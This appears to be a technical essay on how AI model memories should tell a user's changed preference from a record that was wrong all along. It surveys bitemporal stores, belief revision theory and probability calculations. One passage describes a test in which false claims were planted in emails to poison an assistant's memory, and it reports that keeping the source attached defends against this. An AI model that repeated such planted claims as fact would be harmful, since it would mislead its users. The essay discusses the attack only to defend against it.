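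The model that writes the reply also needs to see where each claim came from. Spencer planted six false claims in emails to the artificial users. A system that stored them as claims made by the sender repeated none as fact, while one that turned everything into plain statements repeated three. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop the model from asserting it. In a related test with 14 planted claims, a raw transcript that showed who wrote each message also did well. The tests were small and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences, but the results suggest that recording a source protects the user only if the source stays attached to the text the model reads. If a newsletter contains a hidden line about the reader's diet, the memory should store that line as a claim from the newsletter.

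Sometimes it is unclear from the source whom a statement is about. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer marked "mom", which in one family could mean a mother or a mother-in-law. They keep both candidates until other evidence shows which is right, because a wrong link, once stored, looks like a correct one. The March record could likewise have had two candidates, Mara and her guest.

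A *scope* field would also have helped. If the record had been "chooses vegetarian food; scope: cooking for guests", the lamb in September would not have contradicted it. A memory system that checks for contradictions should compare scopes as well as dates.

*Status* shows what has become of a record, and a memory needs three statuses. "Superseded" means the record was true until a later preference replaced it. "Retracted" means the user has asked the assistant to stop using the record, without saying that it was false. "Never true" means the record was wrong from the start.

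| Status | What Mara says | What replaces the old row | Her diet on 20 June, as known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | "I stopped being vegetarian in August." | Vegetarian until August, then eats meat | Vegetarian |
| Never true | "I was never vegetarian, I've always eaten meat." | Eats meat, from March at the latest | Eats meat |
| Retracted | "Stop using what you know about my diet." | Nothing | No answer that the assistant may use |

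The status is needed as well as the dates because the three cases don't always leave different rows behind. Suppose an assistant has stored "prefers quiet hotels", and the user replies, "I've never had a preference about hotels." The transaction time of that row ends and no new row replaces it. The table would look the same if the user had said "stop using my hotel preference". But in the first case the assistant should reconsider the hotels it has already booked, while in the second it has no reason to think they were wrong.

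*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this set of fields. It trains a small language model to write the memory that a larger one uses. The small model reads the saved conversations and the user's current request, then writes one line for each relevant belief about the user, giving the claim, evidence, scope and status. An order for oat milk gets the scope "this delivery only". In another example, the user orders dinner, and the small model leaves out a vegetarian preference that is specific to the user's partner. A preference for spicy food gets the status "retracted", with the number of the message in which the user withdrew it. For retracted preferences, the training examples name the topic but omit what the user withdrew.

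On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalized answering, the two larger models chose the right answer 53.7% and 48.4% of the time with HabitusMem, nearly five points above the best of five other compact memories. They did better when given the conversation history itself. On VitaBench 2.0, which has models place orders and make bookings, HabitusMem had the highest average score of the compact memories.

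It is less clear how much of this comes from the fields. Lu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote plain text without evidence, scope or status, and it scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on answering. On VitaBench 2.0, its average was slightly lower, but it succeeded in all four attempts at a task more often than the full version, 17.3% against 13.1% with one model and 13.6% against 12.8% with the other. The fields seem to help a little with answering, but this experiment doesn't show that they make a model act more reliably. Neither benchmark result separately measures how well a system tells a change from an error, which is the main reason to want a status field here.

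HabitusMem's three statuses are active, superseded and retracted, so it can't mark a record as never true. It also rewrites its memory from scratch whenever the history or the request changes. If Mara explained the misunderstanding, the small model could leave "vegetarian" out of the next memory and write that she eats meat. Her dinner would be right, but no entry in the memory would show that the June menu relied on a false record.

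### Systems that treat every contradiction alike

Several memory systems for assistants already store valid and transaction time, at least nominally. Mara's case depends on what they record when a new statement contradicts an old one.

Zep, a commercial memory service, and Graphiti, the software underneath it, store facts as links in a graph, such as a link from a person to an employer. According to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of memory systems, each link includes both when the fact held and when it was recorded, with the original conversations as its source. When a new link contradicts an older one, Graphiti keeps the older link and gives it an end date.

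Engram, an open-source system described in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Liuyin Wang, 2026), works in much the same way. Each fact has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Mara", "diet" and "vegetarian". If a new fact has the same subject and predicate as an old one but a different object, and the two clearly contradict each other and are in temporal order, Engram ends the old fact's valid time when the new one's begins and adds a pointer from the new fact to the old. It calls a language model only in ambiguous cases.

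Engram thus records a clear contradiction as a change. If Mara changed on 1 August and the assistant knows the date, that is correct. If the record was wrong and the assistant dates the new fact to the conversation on 15 September, Engram's table will show her as a vegetarian until that day. Engram also changes the old fact's valid time in place, the shortcut that leaves out row B. In the 1 August case, a query about 20 August, as known on 20 August, would find nothing, although the assistant believed at the time that she was vegetarian. A program could reconstruct the old belief from the pointer and the new fact's creation date, but an ordinary as-of query wouldn't.

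In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) made the opposite choice for their store. Every memory has a permanent identity and a chain of versions. An update ends the transaction time of the current version, leaves its valid time alone, and adds a new version. The same happens to row A, but the update doesn't create row B, so after Mara's change, a query about 20 June as known now would return nothing unless the assistant added row B itself. In temporal database terms, each change in her preference retracts the earlier record of it.

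Niksarli and Baheti give the example of a user who asks, "what did I tell you about my diet last spring?" Their software searches for versions whose valid time includes last spring. Strictly, the question is about what the memory contained then, which depends on transaction time. "What was I eating last spring?" would be a question about valid time, and the two questions have different answers if the record was wrong. If Mara has corrected the record and the new version is valid from March, the search would return both the false version and the corrected one, because it filters by valid time alone.

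MemStrata, described in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026), has the simplest rule of these systems. A new statement always supersedes a stored one that has the same subject and relation but a different object. Yadav, who works for the company behind MemStrata, chose exact matching because text similarity did not reliably separate contradictions from restatements. Among 98 pairs of statements, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than restatements were (0.80). The contradictory statements "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, while a restatement may share hardly any words with the original.

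The rule makes MemStrata good at using the latest value, but it treats every contradiction as a change. If someone mistyped the port number and then corrected it, the software would record that the service had moved. Yadav calls the ledger bitemporal, but the fields he names are the start and end of a fact's validity and a link to the newer fact. He names no separate field for when each fact was recorded, and he leaves as-of queries for future work.

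Matching by subject and relation also assumes that a relation has only one value at a time. Spencer found a case where this assumption failed. A system had filed a permanent allergy under a general heading for the user's state of health, and when the user caught a cold, the record of the cold replaced the record of the allergy. A system that files all of Mara's food preferences under "diet" could lose one in the same way.

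### Choosing a winner and keeping the loser

*TOKI* (Ziming Wang, 2026) gives the most precise account of what happens when facts contradict each other. It presents a bitemporal memory system and a mathematical theory of how such systems should write to memory. Two facts contradict each other if they have the same subject and predicate, different objects, and overlapping valid times. For example, "Alice takes penicillin", valid from March, contradicts "Alice takes amoxicillin", valid from April, if neither has an end date.

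Two intervals can stand in thirteen relations to each other, and in nine of them they share an instant. In the other four, one interval ends before or exactly when the other begins. Rows B and C meet at 1 August without overlapping, so they don't contradict each other. Row A overlaps with both C and D, however, so TOKI would detect a contradiction on 15 September whether Mara's preference had changed or the record had been wrong. The overlap shows that something in the memory must be revised, but not which of the two happened.

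Wang finds four strategies in existing systems for resolving a contradiction:

| Strategy | How it picks a winner | What it would do about the lamb |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | Takes the newest fact | Store "eats meat" |
| Evidence-weighted | Takes the fact with the higher confidence | Keep "vegetarian" if its confidence is higher than that of the new fact |
| Await confirmation | Waits for an answer from outside | Ask Mara |
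| Per-rule | Applies a stored rule | Follow, for example, a rule that a user's own words outrank an inference |

Wang focuses mainly on what goes wrong when several processes write to the memory at once. If Mara uses the assistant on her phone and her laptop, both devices may read the same record and each write a new version, and one update may be lost without warning. Databases offer different levels of protection against this. Wang specifies the level each strategy needs, which the existing systems don't state.

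When TOKI resolves a contradiction, it writes two rows. The current row contains the accepted fact. The *audit row* identifies the rejected fact and records the strategy, the time and the sources behind both facts. If the old fact is rejected, its transaction time ends, and if the new one is rejected, it is stored only in the audit row. Ordinary searches skip audit rows, so the rejected fact doesn't appear in everyday answers, but someone investigating a mistake can find it.

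Wang identifies three failures. The audit row protects against one of them, *audit erasure*, in which the overwritten fact cannot be recovered. A second, *belief-drift skew*, occurs when one process summarizes the records on a subject while another changes the confidence assigned to them. Both processes finish without an error, but the summary no longer matches the records.

The third failure, *replay inconsistency*, affects systems in which a language model picks the winner. The model may decide differently if the software asks it again. If it picks the new fact with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

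p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time. A system that rebuilt Mara's memory from her old conversations could therefore record a different diet for her without any new evidence. TOKI prevents this by saving the model's verdict in a log before changing the memory, then reusing it whenever the same question comes up with the same model and settings. In Wang's experiment, versions without a log gave inconsistent results in 17% to 20% of pairs on average, while the version with a log gave none in 245 pairs. Wang also proves that, within the paper's model of database writes, a system whose judge can vary needs such a log or an equivalent. The same precaution would make sense for a model that decides whether a preference has changed or the earlier record was wrong.

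Wang then examined eight systems, including TOKI, for the three failures:

| System | Replay inconsistency | Belief-drift skew | Audit erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, version 2 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| Mem0, version 3 | Yes | In the design, but not in the running code | Yes |
| Graphiti | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Letta | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Zep | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
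| MIRIX | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| WorldDB | No | No | No |
| TOKI | No | No | No |

WorldDB avoids the failures by keeping language models out of the decision. TOKI is the only system in the table that uses a language model for this decision and still avoids all three failures, though Wang, who built TOKI, also chose the criteria. "Audit erasure" covers more than deleted records. Graphiti keeps the older link and its dates, but it fails the test because no field identifies the fact that replaced it. A user could still find out that the memory once contained "vegetarian".

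TOKI has no way to mark a record as never true. Its rows are either current or audit rows. An audit row shows that a fact was rejected and how the system chose, but not whether the fact had ever been true. All four strategies choose between two facts, but telling a change from an error requires deciding whether the rejected fact was once true.

The valid times could carry that information, but TOKI's write procedure ends the losing row's transaction time without adding a shortened version of the row. If Mara changed her diet on 1 August, the current rows would contain "eats meat" from that date and nothing about June. If the record was wrong, they would contain "eats meat" from March. The current rows differ between the two cases, but in the first they make it look as if the assistant had never known anything about her diet in June. An assistant could avoid this by entering row B itself after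 row C, since the two don't contradict each other. If it entered row B first, while row A was still open, TOKI would treat row B as a repetition of row A and not store it.

### What the model should see

Storing old versions can reduce accuracy if the language model then has to read them. Spencer compared two ways of presenting a user's history, on questions about what a value used to be. The model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the earlier value was written into the same sentence as the current one, and 72 when it was given separate dated versions from a bitemporal graph. Spencer attributes the lower score to the superseded versions putting outdated values back in front of the model.

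The difference is only seven answers. The 81 answers also seem to come from 27 questions that Spencer put to the system three times each, and Spencer treats comparisons within one type of question as descriptive. But Niksarli and Baheti found a related problem in retrieval. On eight questions about time, searching current versions found the right memory five times, while searching the whole history found it three times. The history search began with 100 candidates and then removed those with the wrong dates. Niksarli and Baheti blame the old versions that filled the list, and propose ranking the remaining candidates by date as well as by similarity.

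Both results concern what the software retrieves and displays, which can differ from what it stores. Veracium, a memory library that Spencer released after the experiments, keeps superseded records in a graph but shows the model their old values as prose. Similarly, MemStrata compares facts as subject-relation-object triples but gives the model the sentence each fact came from, because Yadav found that the triple alone led to worse answers on detailed facts.

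For Mara, the software could turn rows B and C into "Mara eats meat; she was vegetarian until about 1 August." It could turn row D, with its provenance and status, into "Mara eats meat; an earlier note that she was vegetarian was wrong, because the recipes were for a guest." Neither sentence needs the transaction times, but the software still has to keep them to identify the menus and shopping lists the assistant made while it relied on row A.

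## Weighing change against error

A bitemporal table can store Mara's March record as either a mistake or a preference that later changed, but the assistant has to decide which it was before the software can write any rows. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have studied the general problem of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. The two standard theories are revision and update. Neither can settle Mara's case alone, because revision assumes the earlier belief was wrong and update assumes the world has changed.

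### Revision and update

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of *revision*, known as AGM, in 1985. Hansson adapted it to preferences, but here it applies to the assistant's beliefs about Mara. The agent ranks all possible situations by plausibility. When it learns something, it rules out the situations that conflict with the new information and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones that remain. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier 1995) gives the example of a woman who thinks she left her book and her glasses on the patio. She learns that the book is inside. Since she is fairly sure she left the two together, she concludes that the glasses are inside too. Neither object has moved, and correcting her mistake about the book has also corrected her mistake about the glasses.

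Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave *update* its standard form in 1991. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) illustrates it with a database that places Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in Office 2". An agent using update concludes that someone moved the table, so the old entry was right until then. The agent takes each situation it considered possible, works out the most plausible way that situation could have changed to fit the new information, and keeps all the results.

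The two procedures can give different answers even when the new information is consistent with what the assistant already believes. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of the two people at the March dinner, Mara or her guest, was vegetarian, but not which. It then learns that Mara eats meat. Under revision, it rules out the possibility that Mara was the vegetarian and concludes that the guest is. Under update, it keeps both possibilities and considers what could have changed since the dinner in each. If the guest was the vegetarian, nothing needs to have changed. If Mara was, she has since started eating meat, and now neither of them is vegetarian. The assistant therefore still doesn't know whether the guest is vegetarian.

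Revision treats the facts as fixed, so any contradiction must come from a mistake. That made sense at first because, as Friedman and Halpern explain, AGM came out of the philosophy of science, and the laws of physics don't change while a scientist experiments on them. Update allows the facts to change, but it starts from the situations the agent already believed possible and can't reject all of them as mistaken. In Boutilier's example, someone who believes a beaker contains acid dips litmus paper into it, and the paper turns blue. The sensible conclusion is that the beaker contained a base all along, but update requires them to suppose that something extraordinary happened, such as a failed test or a switch of the contents. In the lamb example, revision would replace Mara's record with row D (she ate meat all along), and update would replace it with rows B and C (she changed).

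Friedman and Halpern argue that much of the difference between update and revision comes from how people phrase their beliefs. "Mara is vegetarian" can stop being true unless it is given a date, as in "Mara was vegetarian on 4 March". They show that if every statement carries a date, update comes very close to satisfying the rules for revision. A memory with valid times already contains such dated statements, so the assistant has to work out which of them are false. They also find that update ranks histories higher when unusual events happen as late as possible, so it always explains an observation by a recent change. Software makes the same assumption when it dates Mara's return to meat to 15 September because she mentioned it then.

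The two definitions are still in use. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) addresses a different weakness: standard update has to accept every reported change, even an impossible one. The paper's version accepts only the part of a change that could have happened. For example, if a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup is broken, the update accepts that the cup was moved but not that it was filled. An earlier version, which the paper builds on, discards any starting situation from which the reported change was impossible. That comes closer to reconsidering the past, but if it discards every starting situation, the agent ends up with contradictory beliefs instead of a better account of what was true before.

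### Explanations that include the past

An assistant needs a theory that lets it weigh a past mistake against a recent event as explanations for the same observation. Boutilier developed one in two steps, illustrating both with a warehouse where trucks are due to arrive.

In Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, an expected truck is late. Either snow on Route 1 or a breakdown would explain the delay. If snow is the more plausible cause, it is reasonable to expect two other trucks that use the same road to be late too. If one of those then arrives on time, snow is no longer plausible, and there is no reason to expect the other to be late. This version of the model ranks only events and takes prior beliefs as given.

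*Generalized Update* removes that restriction. This time the warehouse believes, based on yesterday's forecast, that it is snowing on Route 1, and expects trucks to be late. A truck then arrives on time, so either it sped through the snow or it never snowed. If the warehouse finds it more plausible that it never snowed, it should give up its belief about the weather and stop expecting the other trucks to be late. Like "Mara is vegetarian", the belief in snow came from an inference that seemed reasonable but that nobody had checked.

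For Boutilier, an explanation joins a starting state, an event and an outcome. In terms of probability, its weight is

Pr(outcome | state, event) × Pr(event | state) × Pr(state)

The first factor is how likely the event was to produce what the agent observed, the second is how likely the event was in the starting state, and the third is how likely that starting state was. Boutilier mostly uses whole-number ranks, which he adds instead of multiplying. A rank of 0 is the most plausible, and higher ranks are less plausible.

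The patio example shows how the trade-off works. The woman ranks "the book is on the patio" 0 and "the book is inside" 1. Among events, she ranks nothing happening 0, rain 1, and someone turning on the sprinkler 2. The sprinkler wets the grass but doesn't reach the patio. She then finds that the grass is wet and the book is dry. The book may have been on the patio while the sprinkler was on, for a total of 0 + 2 = 2, or inside while it rained, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. The explanations tie, so she is no longer sure where she left the book. If she had ranked the sprinkler 3, she would have concluded that the book had been inside. So if an earlier belief fits new evidence only by assuming an unlikely change, that is a reason to doubt the belief.

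Revision and update are both special cases of this theory. It becomes revision if no events are possible, and update if the agent treats every starting state that conflicts with its beliefs as impossible.

### Mara's lamb in numbers

Ranks identify the best explanation but don't show how much better it is, so probabilities suit an assistant better. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real assistant. Suppose 15% of records inferred from requests like Mara's are false from the start. If her record was right, there is a 6% chance that her preference changed in the six months since. A person who eats meat orders the lamb on an evening like this 50% of the time, and a vegetarian 2% of the time, perhaps as an exception or for someone else.

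| Explanation | State in March | Event since March | Lamb order | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record error | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0750 | 64% |
| Preference change | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.0255 | 22% |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.0160 | 14% |

Each share is the product divided by the sum of all three. (The 1 in the top row is a simplification. It assumes that if Mara ate meat in March, she still does.)

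Now suppose that she had said "I am vegetarian" in March. The record could still be false, for instance if she said it to avoid explaining her guest's diet, but 1% seems a better estimate of that chance than 15%. With everything else the same, including her order and the wording of the memory, the probability of an error falls to 9%, the probability of a change rises to 56%, and the probability of neither rises to 35%. A change is now more likely than an error because the memory came from her own statement. An assistant can't do either calculation if it stores only "Mara is vegetarian" without recording how it learned this.

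The lamb order is equally likely after an error and after a change, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged at 0.15 to 0.051, or about three to one. It only reduces the probability of "neither", from 80% to 14%. Further orders of meat would reduce that probability more, again without changing the odds between error and change.

Mara's wording could help distinguish a change from an error. Suppose she had said "I'm eating meat again", and that people say something like this 20% of the time after a change but only 1% of the time when the record was wrong. Even for the inferred record, change would then be nearly seven times as probable as error. The classical theories of revision and update cannot use this evidence because, as Friedman and Halpern point out, both treat an observation as carrying no information beyond its content, which is rarely true. For example, trekkers in Nepal who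 learn that it is raining in Boston may also learn that Nepal has cable television. A system that shortens Mara's sentence to "eats meat" before comparing it with the old record discards the word "again", the best evidence it had.

The age of a record also matters. If the chance of change is 6% in every six months, it reaches 31% after three years, ignoring people who change back. For an inferred record that old, change would be the more likely explanation, at about 60% against 34% for error. This assumes the assistant learned nothing else about her diet in those three years, which is unlikely if it ordered her groceries.

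These inputs can be rough when the record is clearly of one kind. With a 6% chance of change, error is the more likely explanation if the record had more than about a 5.7% chance of being false, and change is more likely below that. An assistant's estimate of 15% or 1% can therefore be quite wrong without affecting the conclusion. For a record with a 5% chance of being false, the assistant should admit that it can't tell whether the preference changed or the record was wrong.

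### Most differences are not changes

Across many users, even a fairly accurate memory shows more changes of preference than actually happened. Suppose an assistant records twice whether each of 10,000 users eats meat. Each record has a 5% chance of being wrong, and 2% of users start or stop eating meat between the two recordings.

- Of the 9,800 users who don't change, 931 nevertheless have two different records, because exactly one of the two is wrong.
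- Of the 200 users who do change, 181 have different records. For the other 19, a single mistake hides the change.

The records therefore differ for 1,112 users, 84% of whom haven't changed. A system that treats every difference as a change, as Graphiti, Engram and MemStrata do with a clear contradiction, would be wrong about that 84%. These rates are illustrative too, but the problem remains when errors are rarer. If only 1% of recordings were wrong, about half of the differences would still involve no change, because either of the two recordings can be wrong, while the user has only one interval in which to change.

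In about half of the 931 cases, the old record is right and the new one is wrong, and Mara's assistant should consider that possibility too. If it stores "Mara eats meat" because of one order, it makes the same kind of inference that may have been wrong in March.

### What a third recording adds

The calculations so far need separate rates for error and change. Developers can't get those by counting how often two recordings differ, because different combinations of the two rates can produce the same count. In the example, the recordings differ for about 11% of users. That figure could come from a 5% error rate and a 2% rate of change, a 5.9% error rate with no change, or perfect recording with 11% of users changing.

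Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview people twice and get different answers. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a solution that uses a third interview and the correlations between people's scores at different interviews. A score might be how many days a week someone eats meat. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in recorded scores that comes from real differences between people. *Stability* is the correlation between people's true scores at two times.

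Recording errors weaken the correlation between any two interviews by the same amount, however far apart they are. Change keeps accumulating as time passes. If R is the reliability and s₁₂ and s₂₃ are the stabilities over the two intervals, the observed correlations are

- r₁₂ = R × s₁₂
- r₂₃ = R × s₂₃
- r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the top two and dividing by the bottom one cancels the stabilities:

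R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose answers from neighbouring interviews in a series of three correlate at 0.60. If all the disagreement came from error, answers from the first and third interviews would also correlate at 0.60. If it all came from change, they would correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. An observed correlation of 0.45 lies between the two, so both error and change contributed. Reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.45 = 0.80, and stability over each interval is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

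Heise's method assumes that reliability is the same at every interview and that errors at different interviews are independent. It also assumes that, once a person's true score at the second interview is known, the true score at the first adds no information about the third. Critics have questioned all three assumptions.

David Wiley and James Wiley objected in 1970 that reliability depends on how much people differ as well as how carefully researchers measure them. If diets become more varied over the years, reliability rises even though interviewers make the same mistakes. They proposed assuming a constant amount of error instead.

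Errors are also unlikely to be independent if people remember and repeat their previous answers. Suppose this raises the correlations between neighbouring interviews from 0.60 to 0.65 and leaves the correlation between the first and last at 0.45. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.94 and a stability of 0.69, so it counts some of the error as change.

Temporary changes distort the result in the other direction. If many people try a diet around the second interview and then give it up, the first and third interviews may correlate at 0.55 instead of 0.45. Reliability then appears to be 0.65, and real but short-lived changes are counted as mistakes. Three interviews can't reveal any of these problems, because the model estimates three unknowns from three correlations and so fits almost any data. Checking the assumptions requires a fourth interview or another source of information.

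A developer could use the method by asking a sample of willing users about the same preferences on three occasions and comparing their answers with what the memory had inferred each time. Doing this separately for inferred and stated records would give better grounds for inputs like Mara's 15% and 1%. The results would need to be converted into percentages like these, since a reliability of 0.80 doesn't mean that 20% of records are wrong. For yes-or-no facts, statisticians use latent Markov models, which estimate error rates and rates of change directly from repeated answers. Both methods give results for a group of users, so they don't show whether Mara ate meat in March.

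### Early evidence about one user

For one user, an assistant can start from the group's rates and add what it has recorded about that person. Take the 5% and 2% rates again, and a user with one early record, "vegetarian", followed by three later ones that all say "eats meat". Assume that either diet was equally likely to begin with, that the records' errors are independent, and that any change happened between the early record and the later ones. The two main explanations then have these weights:

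- early record wrong, no change: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.0420
- early record right, then a change: 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95³ = 0.0163

The remaining possibilities, such as three wrong records in a row, are negligible. The probability that the early record was wrong is about 72%.

The three later records multiply both lines by 0.95³, so they don't affect the odds between error and change. They do show that she eats meat now. After a single contrary record, that record would have been just as likely to be wrong as the early one. Once that possibility is ruled out, a hundred more dinners with meat would leave the probability of an early error at 72%.

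A second early record makes a large difference. If two independent early records both say "vegetarian", both have to be wrong for there to have been no change, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05. The probability of error falls to about 12%. (Allowing a 2% chance of change between every pair of neighbouring records gives 71% and 11%, so the exact model matters little.)

An assistant therefore needs evidence about March to find out what was true then. The saved conversation may contain some, and so may a butcher's receipt from that week. Mara's account would also count, even if she gives it in September, because it is about the earlier time. When change and error are about equally likely, asking her may be the only way to get such evidence, although her answer could also be wrong.

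Early records count as separate evidence only if they could have been wrong independently. Suppose the assistant inferred "Mara is vegetarian" from the dinner request and later added "enjoys plant-based cooking" to her profile because of that record. If the inference was wrong, so is the profile line. The probability of error is still 72%, but a system that treats the two entries as independent will put it at 12% and classify the case as a change of preference. The record can also influence her behaviour. If the assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants and she picks one, her choice is weak evidence that she avoids meat. If each derived memory linked to its source, the software could count such a group of entries once.

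### Detectors that compare the recent with the old

Developers have built detectors that decide when a memory should change, usually by measuring how far new behaviour departs from old. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, do this with two moving averages. After each turn of a conversation, their software scores five features of style: tone, emotion, length, formality, and density of information. For each feature, it averages the scores of the last few turns. It also keeps a long-run average, which moves a little with each new score p:

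new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × p

This average changes slowly when β is near 1. The software divides the gap between the recent and long-run averages by a measure of how much they normally vary. When the result passes a threshold, the software can trigger a rewrite of the instructions to the language model.

Sun and colleagues demonstrate this on a five-turn conversation they wrote themselves. The user asks for something funny, then announces a serious task and asks for a thorough explanation of quantum computing. The formality scores for the five turns are 0.15, 0.17, 0.48, 0.80 and 0.85. With a two-turn window and β = 0.9 (illustrative settings), the recent average is 0.64 by the fourth turn, while the long-run average is only 0.25. GPT-4 rated detection of the shift at 97% with the method and 48% without it, and human judges rated it at 95% and 45%.

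But the user in this conversation hasn't stopped liking jokes. They have a new task, and may want short, funny answers again the next time they ask an idle question. In the terms used for Mara, this is a difference of scope. The detector would react the same way if the user's tastes had changed, or if its early scores had been wrong and the later ones were right. Detecting a difference may be enough for choosing the tone of the next reply, but it doesn't justify rewriting a record of what the user used to like. Two of the features, length and density of information, come from the assistant's own replies, so the detector may partly be tracking the assistant's habits.

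Sun and colleagues also added the method to existing memory systems, which raised scores on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. A-MEM's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 17.6 to 23.2 on questions about time with one model, but only from 17.2 to 17.9 on simple factual questions with another model. LoCoMo measures how well a system answers questions from a conversation's history, which is a different skill from noticing that a preference changed. The study also gives no false-alarm rate. As the base-rate example shows, a detector that catches 97% of real changes can still be wrong most of the time it fires if those changes are rare.

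*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more cautious system that learns from surprise. Each belief about the user has a confidence weight between 0 and 1. When the user says something, the system retrieves related beliefs and computes a surprise score, half from how far the statement's meaning is from theirs and half from how strongly it contradicts any of them. It then multiplies the score by a measure of how clearly retrieval singled out particular beliefs, so the score is lower if, for example, ten beliefs match about equally well.

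Two thresholds determine what happens next:

| Surprise | What PreCoMem does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Strengthens the beliefs that the statement supports |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | Stores a tentative hypothesis, which needs more support to become a fact |
| Above 0.6 | Stores the new statement as a fact and lowers the weight of the beliefs it contradicts |

Suppose the lamb order has a raw surprise of 0.7. If retrieval points clearly to "Mara is vegetarian", with a multiplier of 0.9, the score is 0.63. At the maximum severity rating for the contradiction, the old belief's weight would fall from, say, 0.90 to 0.48, and the new fact would start at 0.85. If several food records compete and the multiplier is 0.5, the score is only 0.35, so the system stores a hypothesis and waits.

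Waiting helps when a single remark is misleading. In DiMoBench, a test by Zhong and colleagues, five simulated users gradually reverse an attitude over 350 turns, among irrelevant remarks that use similar words. After the reversal, PreCoMem's accuracy recovered to 84%, while three other systems levelled off at 78% to 80% and Mem0 at 54%. Without the middle category, PreCoMem reached only 72%. However, every reversal in the test is a real change, so the test doesn't penalize a system that always assumes a change of preference and never an earlier mistake.

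In AMemGym, a separate benchmark whose simulated users also change over time, reviewers judged only 5 of 612 corrections (0.8%) unwarranted. This suggests that PreCoMem makes few needless edits, but not that it can explain the edits it makes. Real changes were also common in that benchmark, occurring 600 times in 2,829 logged turns. The same detector could have a very different rate of false alarms in a population where most contradictions come from bad records.

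PreCoMem, by Zhong and colleagues, comes close to drawing the distinction. When surprise is high, it prompts a language model to label the conflict a "Correction", meaning that the old memory was wrong, or an "Update", meaning that it was true but the user's situation has changed. The prompt also suggests reducing the weight of a wrong memory but archiving one that used to be true. However, the published formula does not use the label. It lowers the old belief's weight according to the surprise and the severity of the contradiction, so PreCoMem, too, responds to a conflict without considering its cause.

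An optional version adapts the thresholds to each user. Users whose stored beliefs rarely need correcting get higher thresholds, so the system requires stronger evidence before it edits their memory. This raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 73.6% to 74.6% with one model. The method resembles accounting for how often each user's preferences change, but frequent corrections can also mean that the system keeps misunderstanding someone. That person would get lower thresholds, so the next misunderstanding could more easily overwrite a correct record.

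A single confidence weight can't express the verdict, because whether the record was true when the assistant made it and whether it is true now are separate questions. In the example with the inferred record, there is a 36% chance that Mara was vegetarian in March and a 14% chance that she still is after the lamb order. If she had told the assistant she was vegetarian, the figures would be 91% and 35%. The assistant needs the current figure to decide what to suggest for dinner, and the March figure to decide whether to revisit what it based on the record.

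## Asking the user without creating the answer

If the saved conversation doesn't settle what Mara ate in March, the assistant can ask her. A question takes some of her attention, and its wording can change her answer. People often agree with what they are told about their own past, so Mara may confirm a false record just because the assistant read it to her. Survey researchers who interview the same people every year know this problem well.

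### When a question is worth the interruption

The assistant can order the lamb regardless of what Mara ate in March. Her diet then matters only for conclusions the assistant drew from the record, such as its list of restaurants. If she was vegetarian in March, she probably still likes those restaurants. The assistant can therefore wait until after dinner to ask about March.

Whether to ask at all depends on what the answer would be worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule:

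net value of a question = Σ p(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now) − c

V is the expected value of the assistant's best available action, and c is the time and effort the question takes from the user. The assistant should ask when the net value is positive. The question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing after every answer.

Suppose Mara would spend 10 minutes dealing with bad suggestions if the assistant kept conclusions drawn from a false record, and 6 minutes restoring good conclusions if it deleted them. After the lamb order, the record inferred from her dinner request had a 64% probability of being an error.

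| Action | Cost if the record was wrong (64%) | Cost if it was right (36%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the conclusions | 0 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Keep them | 10 | 0 | 6.4 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should delete them, with an expected loss of 2.2 minutes. A fully reliable answer would save all of that time, so a question that takes her half a minute is worth asking. If 10% of answers are wrong in either direction, the saving falls to 1.3 minutes, and the question is still worth asking. But if both kinds of mistake wasted a tenth as much time, even a reliable answer would save only 0.2 minutes, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

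*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a simpler rule for cases where all wrong verdicts are equally bad. The assistant should ask if the burden of the question, as a fraction of the harm of a wrong verdict, plus the chance of a wrong answer is lower than the chance of error without asking. The assistant's best guess about March would be wrong 36% of the time. If asking is 5% as bad as a wrong verdict and 10% of answers are wrong, the total is 15%, so it should ask.

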